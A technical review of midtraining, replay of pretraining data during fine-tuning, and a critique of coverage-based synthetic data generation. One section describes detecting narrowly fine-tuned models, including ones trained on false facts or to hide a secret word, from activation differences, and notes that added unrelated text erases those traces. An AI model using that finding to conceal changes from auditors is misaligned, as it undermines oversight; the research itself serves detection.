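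Maths midtraining also reduced the final C4 loss after GSM8K fine-tuning, from 3.134 to 3.018. After Python fine-tuning, the code mixture clearly reduced C4 loss at 410 million parameters (from 5.032 to 4.608) but barely changed it at 1B (from 3.075 to 3.070). The 1B model with the lowest C4 loss after Python fine-tuning was the one midtrained on maths, which had gained nothing on Python. The effort term does not obviously explain this result.

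### Predicting the gain from token frequencies

If midtraining works as a bridge, a mixture should help more when it resembles the fine-tuning data more closely than C4 does. Liu and colleagues score the similarity of two corpora from their token frequencies:

$$\mathrm{prox} = 0.4 \cdot \text{cosine} + 0.3 \cdot \text{Jaccard} + 0.3 \cdot \text{JS}$$

Cosine similarity compares the two lists of frequencies. The Jaccard index is the number of distinct tokens that occur in both corpora divided by the number that occur in either. JS is a similarity based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is always finite. The proximity advantage of a mixture $M$ for a fine-tuning set $T$ is then

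$$\mathrm{PA}(M \to T) = \mathrm{prox}(M, T) - \mathrm{prox}(\text{C4}, T)$$

The score for $M$ includes the C4 text in the mixture, so a small share of code produces a small advantage. The team first tried using embedding models to compare texts by meaning, but these gave implausible results for code.

Proximity advantage correlated strongly with the improvement from midtraining for the 70M models (a coefficient of 0.869) and less strongly for larger ones. A few matched pairs probably account for much of the correlation. For the 1B models, only two of the 20 combinations of mixture and dataset lowered the fine-tuning loss by more than 0.02. The score also ignores word order, so a program would score the same if its tokens were shuffled.

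Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, found a similar pattern when they mixed fine-tuning data into pretraining. In one experiment, they trained small models to translate English into Japanese and varied the share of ordinary Japanese text in the pretraining data. As the share of Japanese text fell from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of including translation examples in pretraining rose from about 2% to 5% of the final loss. Every similarity measure they tried tracked this change well.

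The same measures did poorly on real domains. Baek and colleagues repeated the comparison for chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs, and the measures gave different answers about which domain was closest to the pretraining corpus. Only the loss of an ordinary model after fine-tuning on each domain ranked the three by how much they gained. A developer has to run the fine-tuning to obtain this loss, so it lacks most of the convenience of a similarity score.

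### Mixture weight and timing

Continued pretraining uses only specialised data, while midtraining mixes it with general text. Liu and colleagues compared the two in models with 70 and 160 million parameters, and midtraining gave a lower fine-tuning loss every time. For the 160M model, the loss on Python was 2.314 without any code, 2.219 after continued pretraining on code alone, and 2.134 after midtraining on a mixture with 20% code. Continued pretraining on code also resulted in a higher C4 loss than no midtraining.

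However, the comparison changes two things at once. The 20% mixture began after 13 billion tokens, and the pure code began after 83 billion. The model trained on pure code received roughly twice as many code tokens in total, but all of them came late in training.

The best share of code depended heavily on when it was introduced. A mixture with 80% code gave the best result when code was introduced early, but did much worse than one with 10% when code was introduced after 105 billion tokens. Raising the share did not make up for a late start. Performance got worse as the start moved from 42 to 63 to 84 billion tokens, even though the share of code rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and the two later runs would have seen about 50% more code in total than the first.

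Liu and colleagues suggest that the model loses plasticity, the capacity to reorganise itself around new data. A simpler explanation is the learning rate, which their schedule lowers gradually throughout training. By 105 billion tokens it has fallen to about a tenth of its peak, so late data changes the parameters less, whether or not the model has lost plasticity. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found in early experiments that placing specialised data last was harmful under this kind of schedule, but helpful when they kept the learning rate high and lowered it only at the end. A falling learning rate can explain why late code helps less, but not why a large share of code late in training does worse than a small one.

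Other experiments do not support a general rule that earlier is better. Baek and colleagues found that early mixing worked best with 300 million tokens of music data. With 30 million tokens, early mixing repeated the same pieces so often that the model overfitted, and introducing them only in the last tenth of pretraining worked better. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) started midtraining a 3-billion-parameter model at three points in its development. The latest start scored best on a set of maths problems, with 77% against 66% and 62%. They call this result preliminary, partly because the model was already stronger at the later point.

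### Why instruction data helped so little

The 1B model's loss on LIMA stayed at 3.316 after midtraining on FLAN, even though both datasets consist of instructions and responses. This suggests that format, the most visible difference between fine-tuning data and web pages, is not the main obstacle.

Training included only about 2 billion tokens of FLAN, compared with 23 billion of code, and the FLAN tokens came when the learning rate had already dropped to a third of its peak or less. FLAN is also a poor match for LIMA in content. It turns standard language-processing tasks into instructions, often with answers of a few words, while LIMA's answers are long and conversational.

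For LIMA, Liu and colleagues computed the loss over the prompt as well as the response. Most tokens in a LIMA example depend on its topic rather than its instruction-and-answer format, so a model that had learned the format perfectly might still have almost the same average loss as one that had not.

Fine-tuning can also teach the format by itself. Every model in the comparison was fine-tuned on LIMA for four epochs before the test, so a head start in format could have disappeared by then. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of Japanese and English models, reports a result consistent with this. Adding science and mathematics examples from a post-training dataset to midtraining improved several benchmark scores, particularly before supervised fine-tuning.

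Early instruction data can help when it closely matches the later data. Kotha and Liang used FLAN as the final task and moved some of its examples to an earlier stage. Of their three domains, FLAN benefited most from early exposure. The failure on LIMA therefore counts against the idea that any instruction-formatted text will bridge the gap. But it provides little evidence about whether format affects how a model behaves, because a model could learn to answer questions instead of continuing them with hardly any change in its average loss.

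### Midtraining in larger models

The Liu experiments cover models of up to 1 billion parameters and report only loss. Runwal and colleagues midtrained seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters and measured their benchmark scores. Their mixtures contained about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, science and chat. After midtraining, Llama 3.1 8B solved 73% of a set of 500 maths problems, up from 7%, and Mistral Small 24B solved 81%, up from 27%. These large gains are not a clean test of bridging, because the comparison is with models that had no further training, and the mixtures include many worked solutions of the kind that score well on the tests.

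When Runwal and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to four of the models without midtraining them first, three made almost no progress on problems from a difficult maths competition, whereas the midtrained versions improved. A model that never solves a problem produces no high-scoring answers to learn from. Including science data in midtraining also raised scores on a graduate-level science test by 17 to 28 points after reinforcement learning, while changing the reinforcement-learning data shifted results by less than 2 points.

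Midtraining lowered some scores, which an average can hide. For Granite 3.3 8B, an IBM model, the average over six general tests hardly changed, but the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell from 83% to 78%. The mixture contained only short passages, and the model's score for finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 59 to 6. Averaging the model's parameters with those of the original model and training briefly on long texts brought the score back up to 42.

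Other developers have faced the same trade-offs. Ettinger and colleagues found that successive improvements to the Olmo 3 midtraining mixture also improved the fine-tuned model, but that more mathematics and code lowered question-answering scores. The LLM-jp-4 team tried different proportions and chose half specialised and half general text. A larger specialised share had worked well for Japanese, but the even split gave a bigger improvement in English.

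### Replaying pretraining data during fine-tuning

Kotha and Liang found that replay can improve performance on the new task. Developers normally use replay to prevent forgetting, and they expect it to make the model somewhat worse at the new task because part of the training goes to irrelevant text.

They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, nearly all from C4. Only 4 million tokens came from the target domain, which was mathematics (FineMath), code (StarCoder) or instructions (FLAN). The replay fraction $\rho$ is the share of fine-tuning steps that use C4 text. If the model takes $n$ steps on target data, fine-tuning lasts $n/(1-\rho)$ steps. With 64 target steps and $\rho = 0.75$, it lasts 256 steps, 192 of them on C4. Pretraining is then 192 steps shorter, so every model receives the same amount of training.

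A small drop in loss is hard to interpret, so Kotha and Liang convert it into an amount of data. They train a reference model with between 4 and 64 million target tokens and fit a curve to its loss, which they use to estimate how many target tokens the reference method would need to reach any given loss. The data efficiency of replay is the number of tokens needed to match fine-tuning with replay, divided by the number needed to match fine-tuning without it.

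| Target domain | Replay in ordinary fine-tuning | Replay in midtraining | Replay plus earlier target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | 1.87× | 2.06× | 4.80× |
| Mathematics (FineMath) | 1.49× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| Code (StarCoder) | 1.09× | 1.53× | 1.53× |

For FLAN, fine-tuning without replay would need about 7.5 million target tokens to match replay with 4 million. The last two columns use a stronger baseline, in which pretraining and the final stage share one learning-rate schedule. Switching to that baseline alone gave a 2.8-fold improvement for FLAN and a 9.9-fold improvement for code, more than replay added in any domain.

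Replay and midtraining help in different cases. Code is the domain furthest from C4, which excludes pages with curly brackets. It gained the most from midtraining in the Liu experiments and the least from replay here, probably because midtraining gives the model more code while replay gives it more web text. But within a single domain, replay helped most when the model had seen none of the target data earlier. When three quarters of the target data was already in the first stage, replay made little difference and sometimes did harm.

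### Why old data might help a new task

Kotha and Liang offer two explanations, both as hypotheses. Fine-tuning begins with a sudden rise in loss that lasts several steps. Replay makes the change of data less abrupt and the stage longer, so the loss may rise less and the model may have more time to recover. In their experiments, replay reduced the rise only slightly.

The other explanation is overfitting. The model passes over a small dataset dozens of times and starts to learn chance patterns in it. Kotha and Liang illustrate this with a linear regression that has 400 unknown weights. The weights for the new task differ slightly from those for the old one, and each data point contains noise. With fewer than 400 points from the new task, the regression fits the noise and can do worse than random guessing. Adding points from the old task keeps the weights near sensible values and reduces the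 error.

In this regression, a direct penalty on large weights works better than replay. The natural equivalent for a language model is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at each step, but it had only a small and inconsistent effect in the real experiments. Replay may therefore be a substitute for a better form of regularisation that nobody has yet found for language models.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) suggests a further benefit of replay, based on much smaller models (6 million parameters) that learned English and then Spanish. With a low learning rate, the models forgot less English but learned Spanish more slowly. With replay, they could use a high learning rate without the usual loss of English.

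### Replay in practice

The 150M models were too weak to score above chance on ordinary benchmarks, so Kotha and Liang also tested replay on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the chat version on human demonstrations of web navigation. Accuracy was 32.9% without replay, and mixing in general instruction data raised it by up to 4.5%. Mixing in demonstrations from another web-navigation task helped less, although they are closer to the target. When the researchers trained the base model on 200 million tokens of Basque, replaying general web text improved accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%.

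Meta has not released the data behind Llama, so both tests replayed a substitute. The web-navigation test used conversations because the model's previous stage had been chat training. Replaying the original data is better when developers have access to it. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super further on a mixture of its published post-training data and new text that the unmodified model wrote. The model-written text also narrows the gap between the training data and the model's own outputs.

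Replay does not replace early exposure. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned models on music notation mixed with up to 20% general text. Replay slowed overfitting, but the models that had seen music during pretraining still did better at every setting. Replay also does not always help the new task. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixed up to 5% midtraining data into reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models retained more of what they had learned in midtraining, but coding accuracy fell and maths accuracy dropped very slightly.

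### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Loss and benchmark scores can miss changes inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) looked for such changes in 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about how to bake a cake. Others had been trained on bad medical or financial advice, and others had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game.

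The method needs no access to the fine-tuning data:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, in a middle layer, and average the differences over all samples.
3. Translate the average difference into the words it most resembles, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations and see what the model writes.

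The differences revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on the cake documents, the words included "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the activations, the model answered a request for a joke with the title of a baking guide. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 used these clues to identify the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without them, it identified the purpose for 39%, even with ten times as many questions to the models.

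Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" all the time, and the data contains no examples where doing so would raise the loss. To test this, they replaced the component of the activations along the average difference with the original model's values. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tested. On ordinary web text, it fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if they had overfit, while the result for Gemma was unclear.

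The explanation also suggests adding text on other subjects as a remedy. Minder and colleagues added up to 80,000 samples of C4 to 40,000 fine-tuning documents about a false fact. As few as 4,000 samples weakened the traces considerably. At the two-to-one ratio, adding the difference to the activations had almost no effect in any of the three models, though some related words still appeared for Qwen3 1.7B.

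The added text also weakened the intended effect of the fine-tuning, so the models accepted the false facts less fully. This loss was greatest for Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces had disappeared once the first 4,000 samples were added. Training on fewer documents also reduced both the traces and the models' acceptance of the false facts. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as the model can take while still learning its objective. They ran the mixing experiments only on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and they caution that narrow fine-tuning may leave other traces that their method does not detect. Broad chat training left few traces or none, even without added web text.

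## The argument that covering missing features reduces the gap

Midtraining and replay mostly add existing data, which may not contain what a fine-tuning set lacks. Li and colleagues argue for choosing examples that activate the features missing from the set. They support this with an upper bound on the fine-tuned model's error, a value the error cannot exceed.

Let $P$ be the target distribution, $Q$ the distribution of the training data, and $S$ a training set of $n$ examples drawn from $Q$. For a model with parameters $\theta$, let $R_P(\theta)$ and $R_Q(\theta)$ be its expected losses on the two distributions and $\hat{R}_S(\theta)$ its average loss on the training set. The argument has four premises:

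1. The error on the target is at most a constant times the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, plus a sampling error.
2. That distance is at most the square root of half the sum of two terms, the KL divergence between the feature distributions and a remainder.
3. Missing features make the KL divergence between the feature distributions large.
4. Adding examples that activate the missing features therefore lowers the bound on the error.

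The first two premises are mathematical results that hold under stated assumptions. The other two need qualification, because a feature can be present in the training data and still be far too rare or too common.

### Premise 1: distance limits error

Suppose the loss on any example lies between 0 and a constant $C$. Then

$$|R_P(\theta) - \hat{R}_S(\theta)| \le 2C\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + |R_Q(\theta) - \hat{R}_S(\theta)|$$

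The last term is the sampling error, the difference between the expected loss on $Q$ and the average over the examples in $S$. The proof splits the gap between target loss and training loss into two steps, from $P$ to $Q$ and from $Q$ to $S$. For any threshold $t$, the probability that the loss exceeds $t$ differs between $P$ and $Q$ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. Integrating over $t$ from 0 to $C$ shows that the expected losses on $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $C\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$.

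This proof, from *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026), shows that the factor of 2 is unnecessary. Gan and Liu (2024) also use $C$ instead of $2C$ in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, then $C = 1$, and a distance of 0.2 means the model's error rates on the two distributions differ by at most 20 percentage points.

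The "error" on the left is the gap between target loss and training loss. *A Unified Framework for Generative Data Augmentation* (2023), a survey, uses the same definition, which is standard in learning theory. A model that answers every question wrongly, in training and afterwards, has an error of zero in this sense. Developers care about the target loss itself, for which the bound gives

$$R_P(\theta) \le \hat{R}_S(\theta) + C\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + |R_Q(\theta) - \hat{R}_S(\theta)|$$

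New examples that bring $Q$ closer to $P$ may not lower this bound if the model fits them poorly and its training loss rises.

### Premise 2: part of the distance lies in the features

Let $Z$ be the list of feature activations for a text $X$. Because $Z$ is computed from $X$, it adds no information, and the chain rule for KL divergence splits the divergence between the two text distributions exactly:

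$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathrm{KL}(P_Z\,\|\,Q_Z) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_Z}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{X \mid Z=z}\,\|\,Q_{X \mid Z=z})\big]$$

$P_Z$ and $Q_Z$ are the distributions of the feature activations. The remainder $\varepsilon$ measures how much the two distributions differ among texts with identical features. Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{KL}(P_Z\,\|\,Q_Z) + \varepsilon\big)}$$

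The sum under the root depends only on the texts, so choosing different features shifts divergence between the two terms without changing the total. More detailed features put more of the total in the feature term and leave a smaller remainder.

The bound is weak for long texts because KL divergence accumulates over tokens. If the KL divergence between $P$ and $Q$ averages 0.01 per token, it reaches 3 for texts of 300 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 1.22, which is uninformative because that distance never exceeds 1. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the same growth in the divergence between training data and a trained model. In their experiment on a graph-reasoning task, it rose in proportion to sequence length.

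### Premise 3: missing features increase the divergence

$\mathrm{KL}(P_Z\,\|\,Q_Z)$ is infinite if any feature occurs under $P$ but never under $Q$, so covering 99 of 100 missing features leaves it infinite.

To measure partial progress, Li and colleagues replace this divergence with a simpler one, in which the possible outcomes are the relevant features. The target distribution gives equal probability to every feature active in the anchor set, and the training distribution gives equal probability to every feature the training data activate. They also add a small uniform share to the training distribution so that none of its probabilities is zero.

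With four relevant features and a uniform share of 1%, this substitute is 1.96 when the training data cover two features, 0.94 when they cover three, and 0 when they cover all four. It falls by the same amount whether the newly covered feature occurs in half the target inputs or one in a thousand. Li and colleagues do not show that lowering the substitute also lowers $\mathrm{KL}(P_Z\,\|\,Q_Z)$, the quantity in the error bound.

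A feature can also be missing from a dataset by chance, and then the measured divergence is infinite even though the true one is finite. Chen and colleagues give a similar example with a two-outcome distribution. If the rare outcome happens to be absent from the data, a model fitted by maximum likelihood gives it zero probability, and the divergence is infinite however rare the outcome is. An infinite divergence therefore does not show that a missing feature matters much.

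### A simpler argument for coverage

The definition of total variation gives a more modest argument that needs neither Pinsker's inequality nor the substitute divergence. Let $A$ be the event that a text activates a certain feature. If the feature is present in 5% of target inputs and in no training example that $Q$ could produce, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge |P(A) - Q(A)| = 0.05$$

Improving or reweighting the other examples cannot bring the distance below 0.05. Only texts with the missing feature can.

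When several features are missing, the distance is at least the fraction of target inputs that activate one or more of them. If each of 20 missing features occurs in 1% of target inputs, the distance is at least 0.01 when they always occur together and at least 0.20 when no two occur together. The number of missing features alone therefore does not determine the size of the gap.

This argument sets a minimum for the distance, but not for the error. Failing on every input with the 5% feature would add 5 percentage points to the error rate, but the model might handle those inputs well without any training examples.

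### Premise 4: a four-topic example

The mathematical support for adding examples is limited. Li and colleagues consider a training mixture in which a share $\alpha$ is synthetic and includes at least one example of each missing feature. Every missing feature then has a positive probability, so coverage is complete. Whether the mixture is also closer to the target depends on how much of each kind of example the developer adds.

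Suppose a customer-service assistant receives messages on four topics, and each topic activates one feature. The seed set, the existing fine-tuning data, covers only the two most common topics.

| Data | Passwords | Deliveries | Refunds | Closing an account | Coverage (FAC) | Distance to target (TV) | KL from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – | – | – |
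| Seed set | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.20 | Infinite |
| 20% synthetic, split 3 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 20% synthetic, split evenly | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 50% synthetic, split evenly | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.22 |

In the seed set's row, the differences from the target are 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05. The distance is half their sum, 0.20. Adding synthetic examples in the right proportions reduces it to 0.02, and adding the same number split evenly still reduces it to 0.07.

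When half the data is synthetic and split evenly between refunds and account closures, both are overrepresented. Coverage reaches 100% and the KL divergence falls from infinity to 0.22, but the distance rises from 0.20 to 0.30. With the same even split, the distance is already back to 0.20 when synthetic data make up 40% of the mixture.

In the last row, the premise is true of one bound and false of another. Pinsker's inequality gave no finite limit on the distance for the seed set, but it limits the distance to 0.33 for this mixture. The distance itself has grown, however, so the bound in premise 1 has risen.

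In general, if a share $\alpha$ of the data is synthetic, the distance rises or falls by at most $\alpha$, so a small addition has only a limited effect by this measure.

### Does frequency matter?

All three mixtures with synthetic data have 100% coverage, but their distances to the target range from 0.02 to 0.30. In part of their analysis, Li and colleagues treat features as independent and either on or off. The KL divergence is then lowest when each feature is active as often in the synthetic data as in the target, so making a missing feature more frequent reduces the divergence only up to that point.

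They defend simple coverage with an experiment on detecting toxic messages. Scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are higher when a classifier ranks toxic messages above harmless ones. Data chosen by simple coverage gave 62.6%, compared with 39.0% for the seed set alone. Weighting features by how often they are active gave 61.7%, and weighting them by how strongly they activate gave 63.0%.

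These results are only weak evidence that frequency is unimportant. The differences are small compared with the standard deviation of 4.4 points for simple coverage. The frequency weights also come from the generated samples, so the experiment does not test whether matching the target's frequencies would help.

A better defence is that a model may learn each topic even when the proportions are wrong. Suppose that after training on the seed set, the customer-service model has a loss of 0.1 on the two familiar topics and 0.9 on the other two. Its target loss is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$. If the mixture with 50% synthetic data brings the loss on every topic to 0.1, the target loss falls to 0.10, even though the distance has risen from 0.20 to 0.30.

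Proportions still matter when topics compete for limited training, or when the model learns from the data how common something is. About 7% of the messages in the toxicity test are toxic, so a classifier trained on a set in which half are toxic might flag too many harmless ones. The precision-recall score might not reveal this problem, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks messages, not on the threshold for flagging them.

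### The remainder

The remainder $\varepsilon$ can be large even when the feature distributions match. For example, a correct and an incorrect answer to the same refund question may activate the same features. If the target contains only correct answers and the training data only incorrect ones, the feature divergence is zero, but the total variation distance is 1 and the remainder is infinite.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly reduce this term. As a practical measure, they retrieve real passages that strongly activate the missing feature and include them in the generator's prompt. They then bound the mismatch between real and synthetic texts with that feature by the mismatch between the retrieved passages plus the mismatch between texts that share a passage.

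Using the same passages could plausibly reduce both parts, but they did not measure either one. Their calculation also considers one active feature at a time, whereas $\varepsilon$ compares texts that match on every feature's exact activation, so the calculation does not bound $\varepsilon$.

An additional assumption would make the remainder harmless. Suppose that, for any given set of feature activations, the model's average loss is the same under $P$ and $Q$. Differences in wording then have no effect on the comparison, and

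$$|R_P(\theta) - R_Q(\theta)| \le C\,\mathrm{TV}(P_Z, Q_Z)$$

The assumption is reasonable for a task such as recognising requests about burglary, if the features capture the topic and intent of a message. It is less plausible for a long calculation in which one wrong sign changes the answer. Li and colleagues also suspect that features from a single layer are not enough for complex reasoning. On GSM8K, their added data raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points across three models.

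### Losses with no upper limit

Premise 1 assumes a maximum loss of $C$, but a language model's ordinary loss has no maximum, because the probability of the correct token can be arbitrarily close to zero. Li and colleagues note in their analysis of sampling error that language-model losses often violate the usual assumption of boundedness. In that analysis, they instead use a weaker assumption, called a sub-gamma condition, which requires very large losses to become rare quickly enough, but premise 1 still needs $C$.

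The simplest fix is to apply the premise to the error rate, which always lies between 0 and 1. The bound then applies to the share of wrong answers instead of the training loss.

Another option is to cap the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform probability. With a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, as in the larger K2-Horizon models, and a uniform share of 1%, no token can have a loss above about 17. At a distance of 0.20, the target loss can then exceed the loss on $Q$ by up to 3.4 per token. The 1-billion-parameter models of Liu and colleagues had a loss of only 2.2 on Python after fine-tuning, so the bound is valid but of little use.

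The sub-gamma condition also leads to a bound without $C$, through a standard result called the Donsker–Varadhan inequality:

$$R_P(\theta) - R_Q(\theta) \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)} + b\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ describes the spread of the loss on $Q$, and $b$ describes how slowly its tail decays. This version gives a better reason to cover missing features. If the target contains something that $Q$ cannot produce, the loss on it could be arbitrarily high, and the infinite KL divergence reflects that. Li and colleagues do not use this bound, which still contains the remainder and grows with the length of the text.

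### Sampling error and low-entropy data

Li and colleagues bound the sampling error in terms of what the trained parameters reveal about the training set:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R_Q(\theta) - \hat{R}_S(\theta)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} I(S;\theta)} + \frac{b}{n} I(S;\theta)$$

$I(S;\theta)$ is the mutual information between the training set and the parameters. It is zero if the parameters contain no information about the examples, and at most $H(S)$, the entropy of the training set, which it reaches when the model memorises the examples completely. Entropy measures how unpredictable the set is. Li and colleagues replace $I(S;\theta)$ with $H(S)$ and conclude that more predictable synthetic data reduce the sampling error.

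This conclusion conflicts with the aim of diverse data. A generator that always writes the same refund request has zero entropy and produces no sampling error, because the average loss over identical examples equals the expected loss. But the model is then fine-tuned on only one message, so the lower entropy reduces the sampling error but leaves a large distance to the target. Gan and Liu instead attribute better generalisation to the new information that a generator contributes.

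The best reply is that a developer can reduce useless variation while keeping the variation that matters. A vague prompt may produce texts that stray from the missing feature, and a more specific prompt keeps them on topic. Li and colleagues give the generator examples of strong and weak activation for this purpose. But $H(S)$ does not distinguish relevant from irrelevant variation, so the mathematics does not support this more careful claim.

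Several steps in the proofs also have problems:

- For independent examples, the entropy of the set is $n$ times the entropy of one example. $H(S)/n$ therefore stays constant as the set grows, and the entropy version of the bound does not improve with more data. If each example has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 1 per token, the square-root term alone is about $14\sigma$. The version with $I(S;\theta)$ can improve, but Li and colleagues do not estimate that quantity.
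- The result they start from bounds the average of $R_Q(\theta) - \hat{R}_S(\theta)$, in which positive and negative values can cancel. They then apply the same bound to the average size of the difference, which does not follow. A model that ignores its training data has $I(S;\theta) = 0$, so the bound would be zero, yet its average loss on ten random examples will usually differ from its expected loss. Adding $\ln 2$ to the mutual information repairs this step if unusually low losses satisfy a matching condition.
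- They claim that requiring more features to be active always lowers the entropy of the texts that qualify. Conditioning on a variable does lower entropy on average, but conditioning on one particular outcome can raise it. Suppose 99% of generated texts are an identical greeting, and the remaining 1% consist of 1,000 equally likely apologies. The entropy of all the texts is 0.13. Among texts that activate an "apology" feature, it is 6.9.
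- Their final inequality gives a minimum for the total entropy, whereas the sampling-error argument needs a maximum. It also considers texts that activate every missing feature at once. If 100 features are independently active in half the texts each, the chance that a text activates them all is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$.

These problems affect the claim that targeted generation reduces sampling error, but not the simpler argument about distance. The theory also assumes that the examples are independent draws from $Q$, whereas the method ranks candidate texts for each feature and keeps the best ones.

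### What the pretrained model already knows

The bound has no term for pretraining, so it gives the same limit for a pretrained model and a randomly initialized network if their training data and training loss are the same. This makes the bound widely applicable, but it also allows the bound to fall while the actual error stays the same. For example, if the customer-service model already answers refund questions well, adding refund examples can reduce the distance from 0.20 to 0.02 without improving any answers.

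The features themselves do depend on pretraining. The autoencoder finds them in the model's own activations, so a "missing" feature is one the model has but the seed set lacks. For example, the model can already represent a request about burglary, but it may lack training that connects this representation to the desired response, such as labelling the request as toxic. Covering missing features is therefore most likely to help when the desired response differs from what the model would do anyway.

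Fine-tuning can also damage existing abilities, as it did when Yang and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K with reference answers. Adding examples that contain the missing features could therefore protect an existing ability as well as teach a new one. The bound does not distinguish between these two benefits.

Chen and colleagues offer a theory in which the pretrained model is central. They study Best-of-N, a method that draws $N$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response $y$, drawn from a reference distribution $\pi$, is at least $N$ times less likely under the pretrained model $\hat{\pi}$:

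$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat{\pi}) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Lower values are better. If the reference gives a good answer a probability of 0.20 and the model gives it 0.01, the ratio is 20, and the answer does not count as missing when $N = 100$. The model has a 63% chance of writing it at least once in 100 attempts. This measure is about responses the model can produce, whereas FAC is about features that appear in a dataset.

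Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N works when the model has a good coverage profile and cannot work without one. In their graph-reasoning experiment, the KL divergence from the data to the model kept improving during training, while the coverage profile sometimes got worse. For large $N$, the profile predicted better than KL divergence whether one of $N$ attempts would succeed. They assume that good responses to the task appear often enough in the pretraining data, and their guarantees apply to Best-of-N, not to supervised fine-tuning.

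For fine-tuning, a direct calculation shows how existing ability changes the value of a new example. Let $\ell_{\text{before}}$ and $\ell_{\text{after}}$ be the model's average losses on target inputs with the missing feature, before and after the developer adds examples of it. If performance on other inputs stays the same, the target loss falls by

$$P(A)\,(\ell_{\text{before}} - \ell_{\text{after}})$$

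If a feature appears in 5% of target inputs, adding examples that reduce the loss on those inputs from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the overall target loss by 0.04. If the loss on those inputs is already 0.15, reducing it to 0.1 lowers the target loss by only 0.0025. FAC doesn't give the feature's frequency or either loss, so a developer has to test the model on inputs with the missing feature to find out how much the target loss could fall.

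## Finding the missing features and writing examples for them

Using coverage to guide data collection requires finding the missing features and writing text that contains them. Li and colleagues automate both steps with a procedure called FAC Synthesis. They use a sparse autoencoder to list the task-relevant features that appear in the anchor set but not in the seed set, then have a language model write examples for each one.

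For example, feature 286 of their autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, responds to lists of recipe ingredients. The team wrote examples for it as part of a dataset for training a model to follow instructions.

### From activations to a list of missing features

The autoencoder reads the activations in layer 16, halfway through the model, and has 65,536 features. For each token, it keeps the 20 strongest features and sets the others to zero, so a text of 100 tokens can activate at most 2,000 features. Li and colleagues trained it on about 711,000 queries from public chat and instruction datasets, which took 4.4 hours on four H100 GPUs.

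Each text $x$ then receives one score per feature, the highest activation over its tokens:

$$g_i(x) = \max_{t \ge t_0} z_i(x, t)$$

Here $z_i(x,t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$. The maximum is over tokens from $t_0$ onward, where $t_0$ is the first token after the fixed opening of the chat format, because that opening would activate the same features in every text. If feature 286 has an activation of 1.3 at "onion", 4.1 at "cloves" and zero elsewhere in a recipe, the recipe's score for that feature is 4.1.

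A feature counts as active in a text when its score exceeds a threshold $\delta$. The default threshold is zero, so a feature only has to be among the 20 strongest at one token.

To name a feature, the team collects the ten passages that activate it most, each at most 32 tokens long. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, summarises what they have in common, or answers "Cannot Tell". In a separate query, it checks the summary against the passages. For feature 286, the summary describes ingredient lists with explicit quantities. Seven of the ten passages end with a count of cloves, as in "3 cloves of", so a narrower description, such as garlic counted in cloves, would fit almost as well.

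GPT-4o mini also rates each feature's relevance to the task. It receives a written guideline and answers "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", and only a "No" excludes the feature. The guideline for instruction following lists signs such as keeping to a word limit or producing a requested format. Feature 286 received a "Yes" because ingredient lists are precise and structured, while a feature for enthusiasm and positive engagement received a "No".

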